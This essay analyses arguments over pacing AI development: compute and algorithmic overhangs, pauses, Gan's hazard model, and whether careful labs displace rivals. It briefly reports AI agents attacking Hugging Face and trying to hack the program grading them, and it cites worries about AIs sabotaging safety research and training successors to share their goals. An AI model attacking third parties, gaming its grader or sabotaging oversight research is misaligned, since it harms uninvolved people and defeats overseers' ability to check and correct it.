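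Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Conjecture believed that a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game, knew of the technique for a few years before it spread, and that this delay had slowed progress drastically. Christiano disputed this history, saying that several people had found the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. In his view, it caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, so the field lost almost no time to the delay. If he is right, the example also gives little support to the overhang argument, because discovering an idea early cannot give much time back if the idea is useless until models improve.

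Conjecture also drew a graph in which a small early gain leads to catastrophe years sooner. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, replied that the gain in the graph was large, equal to a third or a half of all the time remaining. Exponential growth depends only on the current level, so putting the field one year ahead brings every later milestone forward by only one year.

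Compounding increases the amount of money an early investment adds, but not the lead in time. Someone defending the graph argued that $2 billion of extra investment, compounding at 20 per cent a year, becomes a far larger sum after ten years. Suppose that the field would otherwise have $10 billion. The extra $2 billion puts it one year ahead. Ten years later it has about $74 billion instead of $62 billion, and the smaller sum would take one year to grow to the larger, so the lead is still exactly one year.

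Shah was right about this, but it doesn't support the overhang argument. If growth is exponential and memoryless, none of a lost year is returned later, so r is 0. Lost time is returned only if progress departs from this pattern, as it does when the lab discovers something that others would have discovered.

He answered the main objection by saying that Conjecture had restated Christiano's position without refuting it. Removing an overhang does mean discovering capabilities, but the claim was that these discoveries also have a good effect, a smaller overhang, to weigh against the bad effect of leaving less time. This is logically correct, but it doesn't establish how large the good effect is, and Conjecture made two further points relevant to that.

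One point was that nobody knows which capabilities are safe in which model, so a lab drawing out a present system's abilities may cross a dangerous threshold that it had placed years away. In the worked example, danger began at 32. If it begins at 2, the trick brings catastrophe today and no time can be returned later. The other point was that many researchers might each excuse their own small acceleration, and the effects would add up. Christiano's footnote implies something similar, since r gets closer to zero as people speed up more kinds of progress together.

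Another participant in the exchange said that closing an overhang would be clearly good if someone was extremely likely to close it eventually, closing it early had no further effect on capabilities, and it was not the only remaining obstacle to AGI. The second condition requires that nobody invests sooner because of an impressive demonstration or has new ideas from spending longer with the better system. The participant's ideal case was a button in a world where AGI is certain to arrive in X years. Pressing it instantly produces the first half of those years' research, then halts all research until the second half would have begun. AGI still arrives on the original date, but people have had far longer with advanced systems.

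No real lab meets these conditions, and ChatGPT plainly failed the one about investment. But they describe the case in which r is exactly 1, and Christiano's argument needs only that rv exceeds 1. With an r of 0.5, late time worth three times as much would be enough. Shah protested that nobody should reject an action merely because it has some bad effects, and the participant retreated to a weaker claim, that the benefit of closing an overhang is usually much smaller than the cost. Neither offered numbers for this. (They also disagreed about who should have to prove their case.)

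### A pause as the mirror case

Opponents of a pause in AI development use the same idea in reverse. If developers stop training larger models for three years while chips and methods improve, the first model after the pause could be much more powerful than the last one before it. The formula still applies with the signs reversed. A pause gains a months now, fast catch-up later loses ra of them, and the net gain is a(1 − rv). If late time is worth double, a pause is a net gain if catch-up loses less than half of the time gained.

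A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post written in 2023, estimated the size of the jump:

- Nvidia's leading graphics card for games ran AI models about four times as well as its predecessor. Three more generations would give 4 × 4 × 4, or a factor of 64.
- Methods would improve at least as much, which gives another 64.
- Companies would be willing to spend twice as much each year, which gives 8.

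Multiplied together, these come to about 32,000 times more effective compute for a single training run.

This estimate is too high because Nvidia's generations of cards have come a little over two years apart, so one or two would arrive during a three-year pause rather than three. A factor of eight for hardware and a 3.5-fold yearly improvement in methods would bring the total down to about 2,700. That is still an alarming jump, but developers would have gained more without a pause. The commenter assumed that the largest runs had been growing threefold each year. At that rate, and with the original figures for hardware and methods, three uninterrupted years would have brought a factor of about 110,000. The danger would lie in how quickly developers used the smaller gain after the pause.

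The post questions whether developers could quickly use chips that accumulated during a pause. It argues that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that drives AI progress. Chip makers would invest less in research and factories, labs would build less supporting software, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the remaining work has to happen in sequence, so more chips would not let developers skip it. The post also argues that manufacturers were cautious enough during a boom to leave chips in short supply in 2023, so they would be unlikely to build large stocks for customers legally barred from using them.

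According to the post, a pause reduces the time with advanced systems only if developers use up the overhang in much less time than a takeoff would otherwise have lasted. If the takeoff would have lasted about two years, they would have to catch up within months, or a year at most. If powerful AI would have arrived during the pause, the pause has clearly gained time.

Critics in the comments answered that Nvidia also sells cards to gamers, and that people would still need chips to run existing models, whatever happened to training. One of them pointed out that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs, so research on smaller models would continue and about 90 per cent of the overhang problem would remain. The figure is a guess, but the argument is good. A short cap on the largest runs would leave most chip orders and most research in place, and could well be followed by a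 jump. A long and broad pause would deprive suppliers of orders and be followed by a slower recovery.

### Why the mirror is imperfect

Even if pausing creates an overhang, accelerating does not necessarily remove one. A cap on training stops people from using chips for the largest models while factories keep making them, whereas a faster lab adds to the stock of chips as well as using it up.

Nearly all suitable chips are already in use, so a pause could leave a great many idle, while a lab that speeds up can find few idle ones to put to work. A pause also ends on a particular day, when every developer can resume at once, and nothing comparable happens when a lab works faster.

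The overhang argument helps a lab's defender only if chip production hardly depends on what AI labs are expected to buy. In that case, a pause creates a large overhang, and a faster lab at least doesn't enlarge it. But this requires believing that some of Nvidia's biggest customers have little influence on how many chips get made. If production does depend on the labs' expected purchases, a pause creates only a small overhang, and a faster lab leads to more chips.

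### Overhangs in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, had halted a technology while its main input kept improving, and progress had then shot back up to the old trend. He found none in several hundred graphs, drawn from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of sudden progress, or among technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

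The land speed record came closest to making up lost time. Apart from one new mark in 1947, it made little progress between 1939, when industry turned to war production, and 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, the record rose extremely fast for two years, but it did not quite reach the old trend and then stalled again. Few people spent much money on fast cars, and Heninger thought somebody would have fitted a jet engine sooner if the technology had been important.

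Optical cables fit the pattern of a pause and a sharp recovery even better, but the pause came from the technology itself, because one new generation of cable needed three design changes at once, while most needed only one. Particle accelerators stalled and surged for similar reasons, as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. For alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933, Heninger found no usable data on production costs, but people drank less after the ban than before, so a sudden fall in cost seems unlikely. He also pointed to nuclear power, whose advocates hope that lighter regulation would make reactors ten times cheaper, as they were in the 1960s. None of them expects the millionfold fall in cost that the 1960s trend would imply by now.

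He suggested several reasons for the lack of examples. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and students leave a field that looks closed. Suppliers of the input invest less when they lose a large customer, which is also the main argument in *Against "argument from overhang risk"*.

Readers of the LessWrong version, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, suggested the Washington naval treaty of 1922 as a possible example. The treaty limited the building of warships until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. One reader counted each of the smaller escort carriers as 30 per cent of a full-sized carrier and calculated that the American carrier fleet then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger checked the tonnage of national navies and found something like an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other great power.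 A naval historian persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, in places off by a factor of ten, but he kept his conclusion. Another reader gave what seems the simplest explanation, that America built so many carriers because it was at war.

Heninger's search covered several hundred graphs, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests because few of those technologies had ever faced an external halt. It is still some evidence against a large catch-up after a ban on AI, and it counts a little against the case for acceleration, which depends on any progress a lab leaves undone coming in a rush later. But if only one lab stays out of the field, its rivals keep working and investors and students stay interested, so others are more likely to make up the missing progress than in Heninger's cases.

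### What slower growth in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer something closer to a model of r, although they built it for another purpose. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. In their model the horizon depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of methods, A. The growth rate of A is proportional to

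E^λ / A^β

where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. More experiments speed up the discovery of methods, while each advance makes the next one harder to find.

They derive from this, and from the steady growth of both compute and the time horizon between 2019 and 2025, that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon. They check this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and find roughly the relation they expected, though they don't regard two families as decisive. They then apply OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, agents reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.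 METR has since measured faster growth than the seven-month doubling time behind these forecasts, so the dates are probably too late, but the proportionality could still hold.

Slower growth after 2028 returns time in the way Christiano had in mind. A lab that makes the industry reach the limit of affordable spending a year early also brings the slowdown forward by a year. If AI becomes dangerous well after the industry reaches that limit, the date hardly changes and r is close to 1, but if it becomes dangerous before then, the world loses a full year and r is close to 0. The spending argument is therefore strongest for people who expect dangerous AI to come late, and weak for those who expect it within a few years.

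The equation also implies that a lead from a sudden advance in methods fades, though Whitfill and colleagues do not discuss this. Suppose that a lab suddenly doubles A. Further advances are then harder to find, so A grows more slowly until it is back on the path that experimental compute sets for it. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this kind of adjustment at a matter of months. If it were six months, about a quarter of the lead would remain after a year and a sixteenth after two, so nearly all the time lost to a discovery would be returned. By contrast, a lasting increase in compute raises the path itself. If it brings the whole path forward by a year, every milestone comes a year earlier. This agrees with Christiano's view that r is higher for software than for compute.

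The lost time comes back within about two years of the discovery. If dangerous AI is still five years away, the returned months are worth only slightly more than the lost ones, and the discovery was roughly harmless. If it is six months away, the returned months are very valuable, but only half of the lead will have faded by then.

The model also assumes that only compute limits research on methods, which rules out AI rapidly improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. People who worry about an algorithmic overhang fear this kind of improvement. If it happened, the lab's lead might grow instead of fading, and r could be zero or negative.

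## Whether time close to dangerous AI is worth more than time now

Christiano's break-even case requires a v of 2, which was a guess, and nobody has measured v since. The evidence consists of the record of safety research so far, arguments about what such research requires, and a mathematical model from November 2026 whose inputs are other people's guesses.

### What a late month offers

Researchers can probably learn more from studying a nearly dangerous system than from speculating about one. In a 2023 debate over a proposed pause, one opponent argued that the years before GPT-3 had in effect been a pause. Safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so they did theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran experiments on toy problems. The opponent judged that this work achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. Methods that worked, such as RLHF, came from training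 real language models. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have left researchers testing their ideas on GPT-4 or something weaker.

Late months have the better record, but by less than this. RLHF dates from 2017, when Christiano and others tried it on video games and simulated robots, so some early work proved very useful. The field was also tiny before 2020, and a field that small produces little in any period. If the methods of 2020 to 2023 count as successes, researchers were already learning a lot from models far weaker than today's.

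Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, puts the change later. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or do much deception or hacking. Studying them for those dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run labs more reliably, test models for longer, and work on alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

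One of his reasons for alarm also illustrates the argument, because it involves behavior that nobody could have observed in the models of 2023. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the program that graded them.

Amodei gives no figure for how much risk the extra time would remove. But if he is right, his argument is a much better defense of a lab that sped up AI in 2023 than of one that does so in 2026, because the months lost in 2023 were worth far less than the months lost now.

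AI may also do much of the safety research itself. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a group of AI forecasters, gives this as a reason to save most of any slowdown for late in the takeoff, when smarter AIs can help with alignment and with governing. The group set out four ways for the US government to slow AI down:

- Stop companies from improving frontier models for a time.
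- Make them spend minimum shares of their computing power on customers and on published safety research, for example 70 and 25 per cent.
- Let them use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Cap the existential risk that each company may run, for example at 1 per cent a month.

In August the group preferred the risk cap, partly because fixed shares of computing power gain most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak. (By December it had come to favour limits on research computing power for the time being.)

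*Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a critical essay, attributes a similar plan to Anthropic of racing to roughly human-level AI that can help with safety research, then perhaps slowing down briefly. Such help is valuable only if people can trust it. The AI Futures Project itself worries about AIs that could sabotage research and train the next model to share their goals. AI labour will be most plentiful late in a takeoff, when it may also be hardest to check.

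The same essay describes Anthropic as expecting politicians and companies to change course more readily once there are "smoking guns". A participant in the 2023 debate similarly thought that willingness to pause would grow as evidence of danger became easier to interpret, so a later pause might last longer. The events of 2026 give this mixed support. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the summer's hacks had made safety problems real and that the heads of rival labs backed Amodei's essay. But Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and Beijing dismissed the proposal as a Cold War tactic.

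Those were only the first responses, but governments may be too slow to use a few months close to dangerous AI. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Another participant in the 2023 debate noted that climate treaties can take a decade or more to convene. Visible danger may make politicians willing to act, but if a treaty takes five years to negotiate, talks have to begin long before the last six months.

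### What a late month cannot replace

Soares has argued that some alignment research has to be done in sequence, so extra people cannot make up for lost years. Sandberg had a similar view of insights into AI itself. A month of this alignment research is worth about the same whenever it comes, so v is roughly 1, and acceleration does net harm unless all of the lost time is recovered later.

If AI thinks much faster than people, it could get through the sequence sooner, which would make late months more valuable again. But some steps, such as training a model and watching how people use it, take calendar time however fast anyone thinks. And as Christiano reckoned, whatever speeds up safety research will probably speed up capability research too.

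The answer also depends on how much work remains. Writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The group doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. If the problem needs ten years, a lab that uses up one year now and gives back six months of extra time later makes a solution less likely, unless those six months are exceptionally productive.

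A gradual approach to dangerous AI could also end in sudden disaster. Soares has compared building safe AGI to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. Researchers could study weaker systems carefully and still meet a fatal problem that appears only in stronger ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström wants the car to stop, because slowing to 50 does not avert the danger if the driver cannot see the edge.

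The road image assumes that the period just before dangerous AI gives no warning. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for Amodei's gold mine image, which assumes plenty of warning, because the attack was a warning that did comparatively little damage. But it doesn't establish that every serious failure will have a milder version first.

### State risk and step risk

Whether slower progress is safer depends on where the danger comes from. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which comes from being in a dangerous situation and grows with the time spent there, from step risk, which comes from moving to a new situation and grows with the number of moves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. A model already in use poses state risk because it has new chances to do harm every month. Training a stronger model, whose properties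 nobody yet knows, poses step risk.

Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months. State risk goes up and step risk stays the same, so total risk rises unless people use the extra time to make AI safer.

Suppose that a takeoff consists of ten capability steps, and that each step adds 0.05 to the total hazard and each month adds 0.01. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

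| Takeoff | Step hazard | State hazard | Total | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten months | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 45% |
| Twenty months, nothing learned | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Twenty months, research halves every hazard | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 30% |
| Twenty months, nothing learned, but monthly step hazard rises with the square of speed | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 36% |

The last row is the exception. At half the speed, monthly step hazard falls to a quarter and lasts twice as many months, so the total halves even though nobody has learned anything. In a 2026 paper, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner distinguish risk that grows with time from risk that grows with progress. Gan cites them for the point that racing to catch up could add danger if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

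If step risk is only proportional to speed and nobody learns anything on the way, a sudden jump is the safest way to cross the gap, because it leaves the least time for state risk. The overhang argument treats such a jump as especially dangerous, so its defenders have to believe that people would learn a lot during a slower takeoff, or that speed is dangerous in itself. The second belief is plausible, because labs that move fast may train a far stronger model before they have understood the last one, and several things may go wrong at once. But nobody has measured how the danger of a step changes with speed.

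### Gan's model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a takeoff that begins with what the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. It ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control. The hazard in any month is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion, and in the basic version it never goes out of date.

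At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Labs use half of their computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A month of safety research at that level reduces all later hazard by 8.3 per cent.

Now suppose that labs stop capability research for the first 12 months and give its computing power to safety research. Safety research then has eleven times as much computing power, but safety knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast because of diminishing returns. After the year, each later hazard is about 11 per cent of what it would have been, which lowers the total hazard from 1.386 to about 0.15. The year of waiting adds only 0.01, because the AI at the start is not yet very dangerous. The probability of catastrophe is then 15 per cent.

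In this version, a late month of delay is worth less than an early one. The value of a month's delay is the knowledge it adds multiplied by the hazard still to come, minus the hazard of waiting. With the usual safety effort, this value is 0.117 at the start. It falls steadily, and after month 15.9 another month of delay does more harm than good. By then the existing AI is dangerous enough to make waiting risky, and little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer.

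To make waiting worthwhile, Gan assumes that safety research becomes more productive as AI gets stronger, as in Bostrom's (2026) model, and that earlier knowledge loses its value as AI changes. He then looks for the best month to begin the 12-month pause.

| Rise in research productivity over the takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Probability of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Probability if it starts in the best month |
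|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Threefold | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| None | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Threefold | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Only the combination makes much difference to the date, and even then waiting nine months lowers the probability by three percentage points. Measured by the total hazard removed, the later pause is about 4 per cent better than the immediate one (v = 1.04). One reason is that capability climbs slowly at first, and the frontier covers the upper half of its range in the last three months. At month 9.2, research is only about a fifth more productive than at the start, and by the time it is much more productive, the danger is already severe.

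These numbers are judgements. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months and the 75 per cent as an example and said it was highly uncertain. It also estimated that a well-run cap on risk could lower the probability to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that cap as a year's pause with ordinary safety research, and calculates how productive the research must be to achieve that reduction. The model therefore cannot be evidence that extra time reduces risk, because it assumes that a year's pause cuts the probability nearly in half. If research were half as productive, the pause that leaves a 15 per cent risk would leave about 37 per cent. Other forecasters also start from much lower risks. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 per cent.

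Gan's comparison also isn't quite the one a lab's defender needs. His month 0 comes after AI has automated software engineering, which the AI Futures Project's members expect between 2027 and 2030, on their median estimates. Christiano put the turning point around GPT-3. By his reckoning, every month in Gan's model is late, and the case for waiting until month 9.2 doesn't justify hurrying towards month 0.

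The formula can still be applied to earlier years. A few years before the takeoff, standing still is nearly harmless and all of the hazard lies ahead. If a month of research at that point produced as much lasting protection as a month at the start of the takeoff, the two months would be worth almost the same. For v to reach 2, the earlier research would have to be only half as effective, either because it finds less or because half of what it finds no longer applies. If Amodei is right about the bacteria, research in 2023 was much less effective than that and v was very high. If methods from that time still protect models during the takeoff, v could be close to 1.

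A plan to save time for the end also depends on when the pause starts. Gan tests pauses against a limit on monthly hazard, using the assumptions most favourable to waiting. With a limit of 0.15, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 succeed, a window of about ten weeks. A year of research that starts earlier does not produce enough protection for the final models, and labs that start later have already exceeded the limit. At a stricter limit of about 0.05, which is close to the AI Futures Project's example for three companies, no 12-month pause of this kind works.

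### Catching up after a pause

In the pauses above, labs resume at their old pace even though their computing power quadrupled during the pause. They use the surplus to serve customers, so they don't catch up and all of the extra time remains. Gan also considers what happens when labs put the surplus into capability research.

He considers the case in which safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start then adds 0.028 to the total hazard during the pause. But the overhang makes labs pass through the dangerous levels faster afterwards, which removes 0.201 of state hazard. Overall, the probability of catastrophe falls by nearly five percentage points. The benefit disappears if the pause begins after month 12.8, because the AI that labs already have by then is too dangerous to keep around.

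As Gan says, this result depends on step risk being proportional to speed. If faster steps are disproportionately dangerous, as in the case he takes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the rush after a pause could add more risk than it removes. Bostrom's 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence lists an overhang of computing power and methods among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that people would have had less chance to adapt to weaker systems. One critic answered that a proper pause would also stop progress in chips and methods, and that people could still learn from the weaker systems already in use.

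The AI Futures Project takes the danger of an overhang seriously for long international agreements, which could leave much computing power unused. In an earlier plan, it proposed that countries hold each other to such an agreement by threatening to destroy computing power. The group considers the danger less important for a slowdown within one country, which it expects to last about a year at most before China catches up.

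Short pauses can also fail because other research continues. Lifland estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The estimate may be slightly low, but it implies that labs would recover over 90 per cent of the lost time. Limits on how labs use new models work better. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research. If this applied throughout the takeoff, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

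The AI Futures Project accepts the overhang argument's central trade-off, that slowing down earlier gives more time before the Automated Coder but lengthens the takeoff by less. It says that whether this is good depends on where the risk is concentrated. In August, some of its members thought an immediate, hard slowdown was clearly good, and others thought it neutral or weakly good. They also gave practical reasons against saving the whole slowdown for later. A government may change its mind before the time comes, or agree that it has come only after AI has passed more dangerous milestones. Regulators who have practised on a moderate slowdown will also manage a severe one better. Although its members had argued that time close to dangerous AI is much more valuable, by December the group favoured pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to seek an agreement with China.

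## Whom a careful lab displaces

The overhang argument depends on when dangerous AI arrives, while the displacement argument depends on who builds it and on how far a careful lab displaces a rival (measured by d).

### The argument from 2015 to 2026

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. He thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the message and Altman's sketch of the alternative, a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the good of the world.

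Google already owned DeepMind, and Musk needed little persuading that this was dangerous. In February 2016 he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Tom's Hardware, he also feared that Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, might create an AGI dictatorship.

Anthropic made its clearest statement of the argument in January 2026, in *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call Anthropic's strategy a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground" to less careful developers. They add that commercial success lets the company influence policy and industry norms.

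They refer readers to *Core views on AI safety* for the reasoning behind this. But in that essay, Anthropic mainly makes a different argument, that safety research needs frontier models because the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. A lab could do this research even if it joined the race without displacing anyone. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak complains that it discusses neither how the company would affect other labs nor the incentives that would push its founders and funders to speed up.

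Anthropic has since used the argument to explain why it won't stop alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this reasoning as the main justification for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

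In his September 2026 essay, Amodei named a different rival, authoritarian powers. He wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. This supports the premise that some builders are safer than others, but not the premise that a safer builder takes a worse one's place. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

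OpenAI's founders used the argument against Google. Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, now use it against less careful developers, presumably including OpenAI. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for straying from its mission to build responsible AI. By then he had "started a competitor", as OpenAI complained in a post quoted by Fortune (2024).

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI all still build frontier models. If each had fully displaced the one before, only one would be left. This is evidence against a d of 1, but it is limited, because a rival can survive and still be smaller than it would have been. Founders of the next careful lab also have reason to worry, because Musk helped to found OpenAI as the safer alternative and within nine years was in court arguing that it had become the problem.

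### Chips and money

Chips are the clearest case of one lab's gain being another's loss, at least until higher prices lead to more production. A standard piece of economics splits a lab's purchase between chips that other buyers give up and new production:

share taken from other buyers = e / (e + s)

When the price rises by 1 per cent, other buyers cut their purchases by e per cent and production rises by s per cent.

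Suppose e is 1. If s is only 0.1 this year, because nobody can build a factory that fast, other buyers give up 91 per cent of what the lab gets. If s reaches 2 over several years, they give up only 33 per cent, and new production supplies the rest. These numbers are invented, but there is little doubt that a lab mostly displaces other buyers at first and mostly enlarges the supply later.

The displacement argument also requires those other buyers to be AI developers. If half of what they give up would have gone into phones and games consoles, d for chips is about 0.45 this year and 0.17 later. Finished AI processors have few uses outside AI, so one lab's purchase nearly always deprives another. But the factory space for next year's processors can come from phone production, and in that case the lab increases the computing power that goes to AI without taking any from a less careful rival.

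Even at the start, investment in one lab may or may not take money from a rival. If a fund has already decided to put $1 billion into AI and is choosing between two labs, whatever it gives to one is money the other doesn't get. Musk's pledge to OpenAI, part of its first funding, took no investment from Google. In November 2015 he wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever nobody else provided. He was giving to a nonprofit because he was afraid of Google, so he would hardly have given the same money to Google.

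Microsoft's offer the following year, if it went as drafted, did not displace anyone either. Microsoft proposed to supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. The stated aim was to accelerate deep learning on its own cloud service, so the $50 million discount was meant to increase the total amount of deep learning.

### Researchers

The emails are close to direct evidence of what researchers would have done without OpenAI. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, listed what competitors were paying. DeepMind had offered one OpenAI researcher $250,000 a year, and Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI hoped to hire, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. These people would have been doing AI research even if OpenAI had not existed, mostly at the companies it wanted to beat.

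DeepMind behaved as if it stood to lose. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was planning "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the team, and he proposed raising each salary by $100,000 to $200,000. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, wrote a few weeks later that powerful ideas come from top people and that big computer clusters were less important. If he was right at the time, Google lost what it could least easily replace when a top researcher left for OpenAI.

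Google still loses less than one researcher for each one hired, because it can fill the vacancy with someone from a university, and the university can train another student. The frontier then has one more person working on it, and Google has lost only the difference between the researcher who left and the replacement. High pay also attracts people who would have gone into physics or finance. Musk recommended looking for brilliant people who had not finished their degrees, and hiring them enlarges the pool unless another lab would soon have found them.

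OpenAI also attracted recruits partly by sharing its research, which helped its rivals. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that giving away AI research might increase the danger to the world. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Google lost some researchers to OpenAI but could still read what they discovered there. Anthropic has been more careful. It wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress.

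### Customers

When a lab wins a customer who would otherwise have bought from a rival, the rival loses revenue that it could have spent on its next model. But some customers would otherwise have bought no AI, and their money enlarges the industry. Competition economists use the term "diversion ratio" for the share of customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival. If a company raises its price and loses 100 customers, 70 of whom go to a particular competitor, the diversion ratio to that competitor is 0.7. The diversion ratio to all rival labs together would be a fair estimate of d for customers.

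Dubach reports in *Two Anthropics* that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from nothing to roughly $10 billion within three years, increasing about tenfold each year. Its funding also grew, from $124 million in its first large round in May 2021 to $3.5 billion in a single round in early 2025. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. A valuation is what investors think a company is worth, so the $197 billion increase was not money taken from anybody. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), by September 2026 Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was outcompeting OpenAI.

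OpenAI also grew very quickly in these years, so Anthropic cannot have grown mainly by taking OpenAI's existing customers. If it had, OpenAI's sales would have fallen. But growth at both companies doesn't show whether d is low, because d compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose that OpenAI's sales go from $10 billion to $28 billion while Anthropic's go from zero to $12 billion. Three different worlds would produce these figures:

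| OpenAI's sales if Anthropic had not existed | What Anthropic took from OpenAI | d |
|---|---|---|
| $28 billion | Nothing | 0 |
| $34 billion | $6 billion | 0.5 |
| $40 billion | $12 billion | 1 |

In the last of these worlds, OpenAI would have earned every dollar that Anthropic earns, and OpenAI still nearly triples in size. The same problem affects the funding figures. An investor who bought Anthropic shares in 2025 might otherwise have bought OpenAI's. Or the investor might have wanted a stake in a second AI lab, and without Anthropic would not have put the money into OpenAI.

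Data on how customers respond to changes would be more informative. It would show how much of a lab's traffic goes to competitors and how much disappears when its service fails for a day, and whether programmers switch to another model or write the code themselves when it raises prices. The labs and the companies that resell their models must have good data on this. Without it, a d for customers from about 0.3 to 0.9 seems defensible. It has probably risen as the labs' products have become more alike, because a company that already depends on AI for its programming would now look for another supplier before it gave up on AI.

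### The position of being first

Only one lab can be first to a given capability, so first place seems to be the one thing a careful lab must take from another lab. Altman's email was about being first.

But to build AGI before Google, OpenAI had to either slow Google down or finish before Google otherwise would have. If Google would have built AGI in 2035 and OpenAI outruns it without slowing it down, AGI arrives before 2035. Hiring Google's researchers might slow Google down, but unless the delay were long enough, a careful lab could come first only by making AGI arrive sooner.

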